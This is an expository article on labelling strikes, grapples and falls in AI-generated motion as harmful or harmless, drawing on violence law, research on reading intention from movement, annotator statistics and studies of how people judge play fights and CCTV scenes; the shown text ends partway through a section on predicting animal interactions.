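# Context-dependent harm labels for strikes, grapples and falls

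## What is being labelled when an AI system produces a movement?

A harm label is a category, such as "violence" or "dangerous act", that someone attaches to a piece of content to decide whether to block it, show it only to adults, or keep it out of a model's training data. AI systems now produce human movement as video, 3D animation and robot actions, and some of that movement consists of punches, holds and falls. Labelling it is difficult because the same movement can belong to an assault, a sport or a performance. Researchers use "kinematics" to mean how a body moves, which covers the positions, speeds and accelerations of its parts over time. Context is everything else that affects the label, including the setting, the purpose, the target, any staging or injury, the ages of the people and whether they consented.

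In a straight right-hand punch, the back foot pushes off, the hips and right shoulder turn, the arm extends until the elbow is almost straight, and the hand returns to the chin. If a man outside a bar throws this punch at a stranger who has done nothing to him, it is an assault. If the stranger is choking him, it is probably self-defence. In a boxing ring, the opponent has agreed to take punches and wears gloves and a mouthguard, and a referee stands nearby. On a film set, an actor punches past a colleague's cheek, the camera angle hides the gap, and an editor later adds the sound of the blow. In a karate form, a fixed sequence of techniques that a student performs alone, or in a dance that borrows from one, the fist travels the same path but hits nothing.

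An animator can paste a single recorded punch into all five scenes, making the movement numerically identical in each. Five real people would move differently, and the film actor aims to miss, though a trained boxer who attacks a stranger may well use the same punch as in the gym.

Grapples raise the same problem. A person who wraps both arms round another's chest and lifts could be a hospital attendant restraining a patient, a judo player setting up a throw, or a brother giving a hug at an airport. A backward fall to the floor may result from a push or a patch of ice, or it may be a stunt performed onto a hidden mat or a move in a dance. Falls are harder to label because the person moving may be the victim. Whatever made the fall harmful happened earlier, and somebody else may have done it.

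### Four things a label can describe

A label for a movement could describe the kinematics, such as a fast, straight extension of the right arm. It could describe the act, meaning who does what to whom, as in "a man hits a stranger who did not agree to fight". It could describe the result, meaning any contact, pain or injury. Or it could describe the effect on a viewer or user, such as frightening a child or teaching someone to hit harder.

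These four do not always occur together, even in ordinary cases. An assault that misses is criminal but hurts nobody. A legal boxing punch can cause concussion. The film punch injures no one on the set but may upset an audience more than either, since the director designed it to. The word "violent" alone doesn't specify which of the four the labeller meant, so two labellers who disagree about a clip may be answering different questions.

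Research on generated movement already mixes movements with their results and effects. In *Human Motion Unlearning*, De Matteis, Migliarini and colleagues (2025) set out to stop text-to-motion models, which turn a written description into a moving 3D skeleton or body, from producing violence. The movements they count as violent range from long combinations to "a single punch", with no scene or opponent specified. Using keywords in the written descriptions, they classify as violent 7.7 per cent of the motions in the widely used dataset HumanML3D and 14.9 per cent of those in the larger Motion-X. But the dangers they name are results and effects: misuse in simulated environments, and robots that inherit aggressive behaviour from the data. They also accept that animators have legitimate uses for such movements.

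### What video, 3D motion and robots carry with them

The context available to a labeller depends on the form of the output. Rendered video provides the most, since a frame can show ropes, a referee, blood, a child, or the edge of a crash mat. It still omits whatever lies outside the shot or happened before the clip began, and viewers have to infer consent from cues such as gloves or laughter. When the video is generated, no fight took place, so nobody consented, refused or bled. A label for the act or the result can therefore only describe what the video depicts, though its effect on a viewer is real.

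3D motion data carries almost no context. HumanML3D stores a skeleton of 22 joints as 263 numbers per frame and, according to *MotionDuet* (2025), deliberately leaves out the body's surface, textures and clothing. The numbers cover how the whole body turns and travels, and each joint's position, rotation and speed. Four on-off flags record whether parts of the feet are touching the ground. *Endowing GPT-4 with a Humanoid Body* (2025) specifies that the dataset holds 14,616 recorded motions at 20 frames per second, with one pose per frame.

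Newer systems use the same kind of data. *Kimodo* (Rempe, Petrovich and colleagues, 2026) trained a text-to-motion model on 700 hours of studio motion capture from 170 performers. Each frame contains the position and heading of the whole body, the position, velocity and angle of every joint, and four foot-contact flags, for a total of 333 numbers on a 27-joint skeleton. The only contact recorded is between the feet and the floor, and none of the numbers represents an opponent. The recordings also leave out the fingers, so they do not distinguish a fist from an open palm.

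Text preserves some of the context. The descriptions in that dataset mention styles such as angry, drunk or injured, and a user can type "a boxer" into a prompt. But a user can export the motion without the prompt, and a game studio or a robotics laboratory can then put it into any scene.

A robot's movement starts from similar numbers but happens in the physical world. *PartiGen* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns written instructions into movement for the Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. It describes each frame with 57 numbers: five for the robot's tilt and turn, two for foot contact, three for displacement, one for height, 23 joint angles, and the change in each angle since the previous frame. A separate controller then makes the robot follow the sequence, using feedback about the robot's own state. None of the 57 numbers represents the floor, the walls or bystanders. In the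 tests on real hardware, people accounted for the surroundings, and Huang and colleagues left three of their chosen motions untried for lack of space.

Robots already deliver blows in several of the settings above. In July 2026, full-size humanoids punched and kicked each other before a live audience at a tournament in Shenzhen (Zhang, *Robots battle with punches, high kicks and even fight on*, 2026). The same month, the manufacturer AgiBot released a drama series in which its A3 robot fights two action stars (*Robot humanoide chino se enfrenta a estrellas de las artes marciales*, 2026). Unitree's robots perform boxing routines as well as dances (*Robots perform complex movements at Zhejiang company*, 2026).

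A robot's movement can also cause harm by accident. A G1 was performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang when a kindergarten boy leaned in close and its spinning kick hit him in the stomach. The same kick would have been part of the show if he had stood a metre further back. Lim (2026) reports in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, an article for the Asia Business Daily, that the boy escaped serious injury and that a G1 had hurt another child in March when it swung its arm during a dance routine.

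Some robots now take in more of their surroundings. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in November 2026 that two of the company's robots can fight autonomously using live visual input, according to Global Times' *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (2026). A camera can locate an opponent, but it is harder to see whether that opponent agreed to fight.

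### Violence in public health and in law

Definitions of violence depend heavily on information that joint data lack. The best-known definition comes from the chapter *Violence — a global public health problem* in the World Health Organization (WHO) *World report on violence and health* (2002). It defines violence as "the intentional use of physical force or power", actual or threatened, against oneself, another person or a group, that "either results in or has a high likelihood of resulting in" death, injury, psychological harm, maldevelopment or deprivation.

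The WHO definition requires a person to intend the act, but not its outcome. A youth who hits another on the head during a fight means to use force, but may not mean to cause serious injury. The definition excludes unintended incidents, so it would exclude the kick in Xinjiang unless somebody meant the robot to hit the boy. A punch in a 3D clip is a list of joint positions, and the clip contains no person with intentions. A labeller can guess at the intentions of an imagined character or of the user who typed the prompt, but the two may differ completely. For example, a character in a murder scene means to kill, while the animator who asked for the scene wants only the animation.

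The likelihood of injury is a little easier to judge, because joint velocities give the speed of the hand. But injury also depends on whether anyone is in the way, how old and how heavy they are, and what they are wearing. If a person's face is twenty centimetres beyond the arm's reach, the blow cannot land, even though every joint position is the same. A labeller may be able to infer the likelihood of injury with further evidence, but not from the joint data alone.

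The WHO definition makes no exception for consent or defence. It covers both reactive and unprovoked violence, whether or not the act is a crime. Read literally, it therefore includes a punch thrown in self-defence and probably a boxing match. That may suit a health agency, but criminal law makes different distinctions.

Under section 265 of the Government of Canada's *Criminal Code* (1985), a person who intentionally applies force to someone else without that person's consent commits assault. The Supreme Court of Canada considered the limits of consent in *Jules Jobidon v. Her Majesty the Queen*, decided in September 1991. According to the Court's headnote, which Kostal (2006) reproduces in *A Question on Consent*, Jobidon fought a man outside a bar, struck him repeatedly on the head and killed him. The trial judge acquitted Jobidon because the victim had agreed to a fair fight. The Supreme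 Court upheld a conviction for manslaughter because consent has no effect when adults in a fist fight intentionally use force that causes serious hurt or non-trivial bodily harm. The majority added that consent remains effective for rough sport within the rules and for dangerous exhibitions by qualified stunt performers. Two judges reached the same verdict because the victim's consent ended when he lost consciousness. On their reasoning, punches in a single flurry could change from lawful to criminal even though the arm moved in the same way. In *Attorney General's Reference No 6 of 1980*, the English Court of Appeal similarly held that most fights are unlawful whatever the parties have agreed, but did not extend this to properly conducted sports.

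Self-defence can make a blow lawful without the consent of the person it hits. Section 34 of the *Criminal Code* clears a person who reasonably believed that someone was using or threatening force, acted to protect themselves or another, and responded reasonably in the circumstances. A court must weigh, among other things, how imminent the force was, the history between the parties, and their size, age and physical capabilities. The skeleton file that Rempe and colleagues use does not preserve even size, because it fits every performer to a skeleton of uniform proportions.

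### The vocabulary of labelling

Labelling any of this requires a harm taxonomy, which is a list of defined categories for deciding which content counts as harmful. The WHO chapter uses a related scheme to classify violence itself. It sorts violent acts first by who commits them (self-directed, interpersonal or collective), then divides interpersonal violence by whether it occurs among family members and partners or between unrelated people. It classifies the nature of the act, such as physical or psychological, separately. Under this scheme, the punch outside the bar changes category if the stranger turns out to be a cousin. The WHO calls its scheme imperfect and admits that the dividing lines are not always clear.

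A taxonomy is of little use unless different people apply it in the same way. Annotator agreement measures how often people who label the same item independently give it the same label. Raw percentages overstate reliability when most items are harmless. Suppose two people each label 100 clips, each marks 10 as harmful, and they agree on 90 clips overall. They flagged only five of the same clips. Two people who each flagged ten clips at random would agree on about 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Cohen's kappa, a common correction, divides the agreement above chance (0.90 − 0.82) by the most that was possible (1 − 0.82), which gives 0.44 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a perfect score would only mean that the annotators share a rule, and that rule could be to flag every punch, including those in boxing matches.

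A false positive is a harmless item labelled as harmful, such as a boxing drill marked as an assault. A hard negative is a harmless example chosen because it closely resembles a harmful one, such as a hug that looks like a grapple or a stage punch that looks like a real one. Developers train and test on hard negatives because a system trained and tested only on street fights and picnics can score well by detecting raised arms.

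Whether a flag counts as a false positive depends on what the label describes. Flagging a karate form is correct if the label means "contains a punch" but wrong if it means "someone attacks someone", so the same system has a higher error rate on the same clips under the second definition. Some schemes avoid this choice by recording the movement and its circumstances in separate fields. When there is only one field, a published error rate is hard to interpret unless the reader knows which definition the annotators used.

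## Can the movement alone show whether it is an attack?

A skeleton file doesn't record a person's purpose, but that purpose might still affect the movement it records. Someone who wants to hurt another person may step or swing differently from someone who is playing. If the difference is reliable, a labeller could infer the intention from the movement. Psychologists and philosophers have argued since 2005 about whether such inferences are possible, mostly in studies of people picking up cups and blocks rather than fighting.

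### The surgeon and the sadist

The argument that movement alone cannot show whether an act is an attack began as a criticism of a theory about the brain. Mirror neurons, which neuroscientists first found in macaque monkeys, fire both when the animal performs an action and when it watches another perform it. Some researchers concluded that people understand one another by mentally rehearsing the movements they see. Jacob and Jeannerod (2005), in *The motor theory of social cognition*, argued that this rehearsal is neither sufficient nor necessary for understanding another person's mind.

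Their example is a surgeon, Dr Jekyll, who removes the appendixes of anaesthetised patients. He is also Mr Hyde, a sadist who makes exactly the same hand movements on victims who can feel everything. He may apply his scalpel to the same part of two bodies, once to cure and once to enjoy the pain. An observer who rehearsed the sequence perfectly would know that he was cutting, but not which of these purposes he had.

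Jacob (2008), in *Mirror Neurons and Human Social Cognition*, distinguishes three kinds of intention. A motor intention is the command that guides the body, such as the command to press a switch with the right index finger. A prior intention is what the person wants to bring about. The same press can be meant to turn a light on or off, depending on whether it is already on. A social intention is a plan to affect somebody else. For example, a woman at a party who points to her watch may be telling a friend that she wants to leave, or that the watch is wrong. Since one motor intention can serve many prior and social intentions, knowing a person's motor intention is not enough to identify the other two. Whether a punch is an attack depends on the puncher's prior and social intentions, and on facts outside the puncher's mind.

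To support the claim that rehearsal is not even necessary, Jacob cites experiments in which adults watch circles and triangles move and describe them with verbs such as "chase" and "attack". Because a triangle has no arm, the viewer has no arm movement to rehearse. The finding also complicates the labelling of movement, because people readily see an attack where there is no attacker.

### What a reaching hand gives away

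Cristina Becchio and her collaborators in Italy rejected the premise that Hyde would move like Jekyll. They argued that what people intend to do with an object changes how they reach for it. *Grasping intentions* (Becchio, Manera and colleagues, 2012) collects the evidence for this view.

The first step is to measure whether movement differs with intention. In *The case of Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde* (2008), 13 people reached for an object and either passed it to another person or put it on a concave base. Motion capture recorded different movements in the two conditions, such as the fingers closing more slowly when the object was for a partner. (The group's reviews contradict each other on whether the hand also opened wider or less wide.) *The visible face of intention* (Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues, 2014) lists further cases. People about to pour from a bottle extended their middle and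 ring fingers more than people about to move, throw or pass it. People who were competing reached faster than people told to be fast while acting alone, and people who were cooperating reached more slowly than people acting slowly alone.

*Cues to intention* (2011) tested whether viewers can recognise an intention from the movement alone. Its clips showed a person reaching for a wooden block to cooperate, to compete or to act alone. The experimenters cut each clip when the fingers touched the block, so viewers saw neither the partner nor what happened next. Viewers could still tell the intentions apart, and hiding the person's head and shoulders made no significant difference. Manera, Becchio and colleagues (2011) then replaced the film with three points of light, on the wrist, thumb and index finger. Accuracy fell only from 76 per cent with video to 72 per cent with the lights, and viewers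 relied on the same features of the movement in both.

Ansuini, Cavallo and colleagues take the argument furthest in *Intentions in the brain* (2015). They hypothesise that people predict actions from movement rather than from context, so that Dr Watson could recognise Hyde by the way he reached for the scalpel, even in an operating theatre. Their behavioural evidence is again about bottles, blocks and food. The 2014 paper comes closer to violence with a quarrel at King's College, Cambridge, in 1946, when Ludwig Wittgenstein picked up a poker while arguing with Karl Popper. Ansuini and colleagues conclude that the way he brandished it revealed his intention, but they rely on the account of Popper, who was hardly neutral.

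### Ordinary movements are harder to read

Most of the successful tests used selected clips. The experimenters in *Cues to intention* measured the movements first and then showed viewers the ones that best represented each intention. In *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*, Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) found that viewers' success varied from clip to clip with how strongly each movement displayed a few telling features. *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics* (Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius, 2021) reports that when Cavallo, Koul and colleagues showed viewers the full range of reaches for drinking and pouring, rather than the most typical ones, viewers could not predict the intention at all. The experiments in *Doing It Your Way* suggest that some people are also harder to read because their personal style of reaching reveals less about what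 they intend.

Rutkowska and colleagues tested scenes closer to daily life. Four actors reached for four different cups, either to drink or to move the cup elsewhere, and wore hats that hid their eyes. Thirty people watched 64 of these reaches in a laboratory and predicted which action would follow. Their median score was 50.8 per cent, which was only just statistically significant. The researchers then registered their hypothesis and analysis in advance and repeated the task online with 50 people, whom they told to watch the arm and hand. The average score was 46.9 per cent. They calculated that the data were about 25 times more probable if viewers could not beat guessing than if they could. Nobody measured the actors' movements, so it is unclear whether the clips contained no clues or clues too faint to see.

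The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Jacob and Jeannerod say that identical movements can serve opposite ends, and average differences cannot refute that. Becchio's group shows that people with different intentions often move differently, but some of the differences arise because the next action requires them. A person about to pour, for example, must hold the bottle in a way that allows pouring. Hyde has no such reason to move differently, since his next movement is stipulated to be the same as Jekyll's, and neither does a boxer who throws his usual combination at a stranger. The results on competition and cooperation are better evidence for Becchio, since the tasks were similar and the attitude differed, but they fall far short of showing that malice is visible in a punch.

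The argument is even weaker for generated movement. Becchio's claim is about people, whose intentions shape how they move. A text-to-motion model may reproduce the look of an angry performer in its training data, but nobody in the clip is angry. Some of the clues are also missing, because two of Manera's three lights were on the finger and thumb, and the studio recordings used to train Kimodo leave out the fingers.

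### Martial arts, dance and nine pigeons

Broad styles of movement are much easier to tell apart than intentions. In *Discrimination of Complex Human Behavior by Pigeons (Columba livia) and Humans*, Qadri, Sayde and Cook (2014) taught nine pigeons and most of a group of 60 people to distinguish martial arts from Indian dance. Everyone saw the same digital figure, animated with motion-capture recordings from Carnegie Mellon University, in four sequences of each style and from twelve camera positions. There was no costume, music or setting to go by, so the two styles differed only in their poses and movement.

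A pigeon saw either a 20-second video or a single frozen frame of a figure dancing or doing martial arts. For some birds, pecking at the dance earned grain and pecking at the martial arts led to a period in the dark, and for the others it was the reverse. Four birds with experience of moving images were clearly learning by the third session, and they then recognised sequences they had never seen. Their pecking at the two styles began to differ within half a second, before the figure could move much. After about two seconds, the difference became larger for videos than for stills. Qadri and colleagues infer that the birds first used the pose and then added information from the movement. The five less experienced birds also learned, but took longer to benefit from the motion.

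Participants had to choose between two squares, with no hint of what the categories were. Nineteen never learned, and most of those had been attending to irrelevant things such as the position of the head. Those who did learn could transfer the skill between videos and stills. Learners trained only on videos scored 89.4 per cent when they first saw stills, and those trained only on stills scored 95.1 per cent on videos.

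So the styles differ in ways that a bird with no experience of either can detect. Qadri and colleagues describe the martial arts poses as more closed, defensive and stable, while the dancer more often had open arms and a high centre of gravity. This result is encouraging for a label that means "martial arts technique", but it doesn't show whether a given strike is an attack, because the figure was alone in every clip and hit nobody. Also, all the dance came from one numbered subject in the database and all the martial arts from another, so the birds may partly have learned to tell two performers apart.

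### Real, pulled and acted blows

A more useful comparison would have the same person throw a punch at full force, then stop it short of a partner's face, then fake it for a camera, with markers on the joints throughout. Research on acted aggression only comes close to this comparison. *Hyperscanning EEG and Classification Based on Riemannian Geometry* describes an earlier study, also of acted gestures, in which actors pretended to throw a ball to a partner in neutral, festive and increasingly violent ways. The researchers measured the main features of each kind of throw, and viewers could recognise the intent even when morphing had removed the actors' facial expressions. *Vitality Forms Expressed by Others Modulate Our Own Motor Response* used a milder contrast. Two actors performed giving and taking actions either gently or rudely, and the researchers recorded the arm's speed using a marker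 on the wrist.

Manner, then, is something that viewers can see and instruments can measure. But these actors produced a violent manner on request, with no ball and no victim. A good stage punch has the manner of a real one because the performer deliberately reproduces it, so a classifier based on manner may well flag a skilled stunt performer and miss a clumsy assailant. The missing study could follow a basketball experiment that Ansuini and colleagues mention. Viewers saw a player as points of light and judged whether he was about to throw the ball or only mime a throw. The same test with real and pulled punches would show how well viewers can tell them apart by movement alone.

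A fist that stops short has to slow down before it reaches the target, and joint positions over time show this if the recording is fine enough. Force is harder to judge from movement. *Evaluating Martial Arts Punching Kinematics Using a Vision and Inertial Sensing System* describes a television test in which four fighters from different disciplines threw their strongest punch. The boxer's punch was the hardest, at 4,417 newtons. The kung fu fighter, who was visibly lighter than the others, had an extremely fast fist but the weakest punch, at 2,722 newtons.

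Joint positions alone cannot show how hard a punch lands, because force depends on the mass behind the fist as well as on how abruptly the fist stops. Suppose a fist travelling at 8 metres per second stops in a hundredth of a second, an average deceleration of 800 metres per second squared. With an effective mass of 3 kilograms behind it, the average force is 2,400 newtons (3 × 800). With 5 kilograms, it is 4,000 newtons, yet the joint positions could be the same. HumanML3D, with 20 poses per second, would also miss the stop, since its poses are 50 milliseconds apart and a fist at that speed travels 40 centimetres between them.

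Even a perfect recording of a fist stopping does not show whether the puncher stopped it deliberately or it hit a jaw. If the file contains a second skeleton in the same space, a labeller can often tell from the distance between the fist and the head, but with only one skeleton the labeller has to guess.

### Same joint positions, opposite labels

The limit that recurs in these examples has a short proof. *Conditional Compatibility Learning for Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Stricker and Rambach, 2026) is about photographs of ordinary things in the wrong place, such as a runner on a highway instead of a track. In its notation, *a* is the subject, *c* is the context, *g(a, c)* is the picture, and *h(a, c)* is the correct label, which is 0 for normal or 1 for anomalous. A detector *f* first turns a picture *x* into a representation *φ(x)*, which is a list of numbers, and then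 applies a decision rule *ψ* to that list, so *f(x) = ψ(φ(x))*.

Now take the same subject in two contexts, *c* and *c′*, and suppose that

*φ(g(a, c)) = φ(g(a, c′))* but *h(a, c) ≠ h(a, c′)*.

The proposition is that *f* cannot label both pictures correctly. To prove it, call the pictures *x* and *x′*. Their representations are equal, so *ψ* gives the same output for both, and *f(x) = f(x′)*. If both labels were correct, *f(x)* would equal *h(a, c)* and *f(x′)* would equal *h(a, c′)*, so *h(a, c)* would equal *h(a, c′)*. This contradicts the assumption that the correct labels differ.

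The proof needs only the fact that a function cannot give two outputs for one input. Mishra and colleagues consider only still images, but the proof does not depend on that, so *x* can also be a clip. Let *a* be a recorded punch, *c* the scene around it, and *φ* the step that discards everything except the joint positions. If the same punch is placed in a boxing match and in an assault, the two clips have equal representations but opposite correct labels, at least where the label is about the act. Every classifier that uses only joint positions therefore mislabels at least one of them. A bigger network or more skeleton clips will not change that, but an extra input that differs between the scenes might.

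Letting the classifier output a probability doesn't help much either. At best, it can learn how often that exact punch is part of an assault. If that is 5 times in 100, the most accurate single label is "harmless", which is right 95 per cent of the time and misses all five assaults.

The proposition applies only where the two representations really coincide. Two living people never move alike to the millimetre, and once the numbers differ, a classifier may have something to work with. The question then becomes the one that Becchio and Rutkowska were testing, whether the difference carries any information about intention. Mishra and colleagues stretch their result a little here. They use it to explain why existing detectors fail on pictures whose representations are merely close together, and a classifier can in principle separate points that are close. (Their own detector, which represents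 subject and context separately, did better than the earlier ones.)

An attack and a harmless movement may be hard to tell apart in the recorded data even if the performers moved differently. Fitting every performer to a uniform skeleton and keeping only 20 poses a second both remove differences between the original movements. Two punches that a good coach could tell apart may end up almost the same in the file.

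### Which facts the joints can settle

The proposition suggests testing any proposed label by asking whether the fact behind it could have been different with every joint position unchanged.

Within the limits of the frame rate, a labeller can determine speed from the kinematics, because a faster punch has different positions at different times. The same is true of the path of the fist, the point where it stopped and the direction in which a body fell. Evidence from pigeons suggests that style can also be identified from movement well enough for practical purposes. Force can be determined only in part. A labeller who assumes a range of body weights can estimate a range of forces, but not a single value.

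Movement alone cannot show whether people have consented. A punch can look the same whether or not two people agreed to spar. In a grapple, one of them can withdraw consent halfway through a hold, and the joint data will include the signal if she taps the mat but not if she says "stop". The age of the person underneath and the purpose of the person on top can also differ without any difference in joint positions. Movement gives some evidence about the cause of a fall, since a foot that slides forward suggests ice and a chest that moves first suggests a push, but stunt performers rehearse these same details.

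A classifier can still guess whether a movement is an attack. A fist that returns to the chin suggests training, training suggests a gym, and most punches in gyms are consensual. Such a guess may be right most of the time on recordings of real people, but it relies on the context in which a movement usually occurs. It will fail when a trained boxer attacks someone, or when a user asks a model for a murder scene in which the killer punches with good technique.

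A file with two skeletons can show who moved first, but that is not always who started the fight. A threat may come before the first blow, and it may be only a spoken sentence. Much also depends on where the clip starts. If an editor trims a shove from the beginning, the man who responded to it appears to have struck first, even though every joint position in the remaining frames is accurate.

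## How reliably do people tell real fighting from play, and what sways them?

People watching video clips usually tell real fighting from play more accurately than chance, but they make many mistakes, and details unrelated to the act can change their answers. Psychologists have tested this mainly with children fighting in playgrounds and strangers meeting on city streets. Viewers' accuracy matters because labels on violent footage usually begin with people watching clips. Viewers have more information than a classifier that reads joint positions, because they can see faces, hear laughter and notice whether two boys walk off together afterwards.

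### Play fights and real fights at school

Michael Boulton showed children aged 8 and 11, and later 44 adults, an edited videotape of playful and aggressive fights between middle-school pupils. He asked them to say whether each fight was playful or aggressive, and why. *A Comparison of Adults' and Children's Abilities to Distinguish between Aggressive and Playful Fighting* (Boulton, 1993) reports that most adults gave the same answers as most children. All 20 men and 22 of the 24 women agreed with the standard classification significantly more often than chance. The adults made fewer errors than the 8-year-olds but did about as well as the 11-year-olds, so most of the skill seems to develop before secondary school.

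Among the adults, men were more likely to mistake aggression for play than the reverse, and women were more likely to mistake play for aggression. An all-male team of similar annotators would probably miss some real fights, and an all-female team would probably label some play as fighting.

When the adults explained their choices, they most often mentioned the physical actions, what they thought the children intended, facial expressions, and whether the children stayed together or separated afterwards. A clip that ends with the final blow omits this last cue.

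Researchers use similar criteria to identify play. Smith and StGeorge (2022), in *Play fighting (rough-and-tumble play) in children*, list smiles and laughter, restraint, swapping roles, an invitation at the start, and staying together at the end. They add that the distinction is less clear in adolescence, when restraint and role-swapping become less obvious and one boy may use the pretence of play to show that he is stronger. A rule that works for 8-year-olds may therefore fail for 15-year-olds.

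Much younger children can describe some of the differences. For *Play fighting at the playground* (2025), researchers in Portugal interviewed 56 preschoolers aged four to six, in groups of four. The children said that both kinds of fight include hitting, pushing and punching, but that people in a real fight hit harder, don't hold back and aim at forbidden places such as the stomach and mouth. Twelve of them could not name any difference. Some described play fighting as fast and others as slow. Their remarks are not measurements, but they suggest that speed, which is relatively easy to calculate from joint data, may not separate play from fighting well.

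The people in a fight know things that spectators do not. Smith, Smees and Pellegrini (2004), in *Play fighting and real fighting*, showed children aged five to eight videos of fights they had taken part in and of fights between other children. Participants gave more and better reasons for their judgments than non-participants did, such as the rules of the game they had been playing. This knowledge was clearest straight after the fight and partly remained a week later. Participants were also more likely to describe play fighting as friendly, with no hurt or showing off.

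Even with a good picture, a careful outsider may therefore lack the information needed to judge. But participants aren't neutral, since a child who expects a telling-off has a reason to say it was only a game.

Schäfer and Smith (1996), in *Teachers' perceptions of play fighting and real fighting in primary school*, gave 30 teachers a questionnaire, then showed them and 20 children aged five to seven a film of 20 fights. The teachers reported trouble telling play from real fighting on about a third of occasions at school, sometimes because children had told them something false and sometimes because they had missed part of a complicated sequence. When judging the film, the teachers tended to agree with the children and mentioned a wider range of cues.

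Their estimate of how often play turns serious was much further from what observers have found. They thought nearly a third of play fights would become real ones. Observers who followed 44 Sheffield boys aged six to eight saw this happen in only 1 per cent of play fights, according to *When is a fight not a fight?*, an article in the teachers' magazine Tes. The Portuguese researchers cite earlier work that puts the figure at about 0.3 per cent.

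The teachers also believed that play fights were twice as common as real fights. Out of 200 play fights, about 60 would turn serious by the teachers' estimate, but only two by the Sheffield rate. Peter Smith, one of the researchers, suggested to Tes that teachers were thinking of a few troublemakers involved in a disproportionate share of the fights that turn nasty. A content moderator who mostly sees clips that users have reported could get the same false impression.

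Experience may still help. Smith and StGeorge mention an American study in which preschool teachers with more education and experience were better at distinguishing boys' play from aggression. Research on professional security camera operators is less encouraging about the value of experience.

### Seeing a fight coming

Boulton's viewers watched the fights themselves. Viewers in most surveillance studies have to predict whether a fight will happen.

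Several experiments have used a set of clips drawn from more than 800 hours of footage from British streets. *Patterns of saliency and semantic features distinguish gaze of expert and novice* (Peng, Burling and colleagues, 2024) describes how four research assistants searched the footage for scenes that ended in physical aggression. The final 36 clips last 16 seconds each and are divided equally into "fight", "confrontation", "playful" and "neutral". The researchers matched the categories for location, time of day and number of people, which makes the playful and confrontational clips good hard negatives.

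The fight clips stop before the violence starts, so viewers never see a blow. They rate how likely the scene is to end in violence, from 1 to 6, and a rating of 4 or more on a fight clip counts as correct. The label "fight" describes what happened after the clip, so a viewer who sees nothing violent in it may be right about every frame and still be marked wrong.

People can predict to some extent whether a scene will lead to a fight or vandalism. In *What happens next?*, Troscianko, Holmes and colleagues (2004) showed 100 street scenes to 50 professional observers and 50 untrained students. Eighteen scenes led to a fight or vandalism, 18 were close matches that led to no crime, and 64 were ordinary. Both groups could tell the scenes that led to crime from the rest, and gestures and body position were important clues. The professionals did no better than the students, classifying 69.5 per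 cent of the scenes that led to crime and their matches correctly, against the students' 72 per cent, according to Crundall and Eyre-Jackson in *Predicting criminal incidents on the basis of non-verbal behaviour*.

Other comparisons are small and inconsistent. Grant and Williams found that 12 camera operators classified 55.5 per cent of clips correctly, compared with 46.5 per cent for 12 members of the public. The difference was not statistically significant, and guessing would get half of the clips right. According to The Psychologist's summary, people who correctly noticed who belonged with whom also tended to predict crimes well. Petrini, McAleer and colleagues (2014), in *Experience in judging intent to harm modulates parahippocampal activity*, scanned the brains of 15 operators and 15 novices while they watched the four kinds of clip. Peng and colleagues, however, cite that study's behavioural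 results as evidence that operators are more sensitive to harmful intentions.

### Better judgment or more suspicion

A percentage of correct answers can't show whether experienced viewers see more or merely expect more trouble. Signal detection theory, a set of methods for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates the two. Let *H* be the proportion of crime clips that a viewer flags, and *F* the proportion of harmless clips that the same viewer flags. The function *z* converts each proportion into a position on a standard normal curve, with 50 per cent at zero. Then

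*d′ = z(H) − z(F)* and *c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]*.

The first number, *d′*, is sensitivity, meaning how well the viewer separates the two kinds of clip. The second, *c*, is the criterion, and a negative value means the viewer flags clips readily.

Suppose Ann flags 73 of 100 crime clips and 35 of 100 harmless ones, which gives her a *d′* of 1.0 and a *c* of −0.1. Ben flags 90 of the crime clips and 61 of the harmless ones. His *d′* is also 1.0, so he is no better than Ann at telling the clips apart, but his *c* is −0.8 because he flags clips more readily. He catches 17 more crimes than Ann and wrongly flags 26 more harmless clips.

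Crundall and Eyre-Jackson showed 30 police officers and 30 members of the public 20 clips from cameras in Nottingham. Half the clips stopped just before an assault, a theft or criminal damage, and the other half led to no crime. The officers were much readier to predict a crime, whichever kind of clip they were watching. When the screen went black at the end of the clip, they were also slightly better at telling the two kinds apart, but this difference fell short of the usual statistical threshold (p = 0.078). When the last frame stayed on the screen for three seconds, the public did as well as the police.

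Crundall and Eyre-Jackson suggest that experienced people look at the right part of the scene at the right moment, while others need extra time with the frozen picture to notice the same things. If so, the advantage matters to someone watching live cameras but much less to an annotator, who can pause and rewind. Officers' readiness to flag scenes would probably remain, though. The researchers suggest that it arises because officers see more crimes than other people do, and because they may have learned that missing a crime is worse than raising a false alarm. Both reasons could be sensible on patrol but quite wrong for labelling dance videos.

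Experienced observers also agree more with one another. Howard, Troscianko and colleagues (2013), in *Suspiciousness perception in dynamic scenes*, asked 11 trained operators from Manchester's control room and 33 students to push a joystick forward as a street scene became more suspicious. Both groups were equally suspicious on average, but the operators' ratings were closer together from moment to moment, and the operators looked at more similar parts of the screen. Howard and colleagues attribute this to "knowing what to look for". They did not measure whether anything criminal was about to happen, so the operators could have shared a useful skill or just the habits of one control room.

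The operators in the 2024 study had similar opportunities to copy one another. They had spent an average of roughly 10,000 hours watching cameras, but only four of the 11 had formal training in spotting suspicious behaviour, and most of that came from colleagues. Peng and colleagues tracked their eyes and used an image-recognition network to describe what was at the centre of each person's gaze. The average correlation was 0.69 between two operators and 0.67 between two novices, a small but statistically reliable difference. The operators also looked more at faces and clothing than the novices did. Faces are a sensible place to look for hostility. Clothing may help to show who belongs to which group, but relying on it can also introduce prejudice.

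*The critical role of threat detection and movement behavior assessment*, a review of the field, reports that operators did no better than lay people on a more general test of reading body language. Operators scored 0.71 and lay people 0.72.

### Children, dogs and macaques

Experience with the species involved might help more than experience with fights. Donnier, Kovács and colleagues (2020), in *Experience has a limited effect on humans' ability to predict the outcome*, tested 77 people. Some had been in almost daily contact with dogs, children or monkeys and apes for at least a year, and the rest had no such experience. They watched clips of two to five seconds, each showing a pair of children, dogs or macaques and ending ten frames before the pair interacted. They chose whether the outcome would be aggressive, playful or neutral, so guessing would score 33 per cent.

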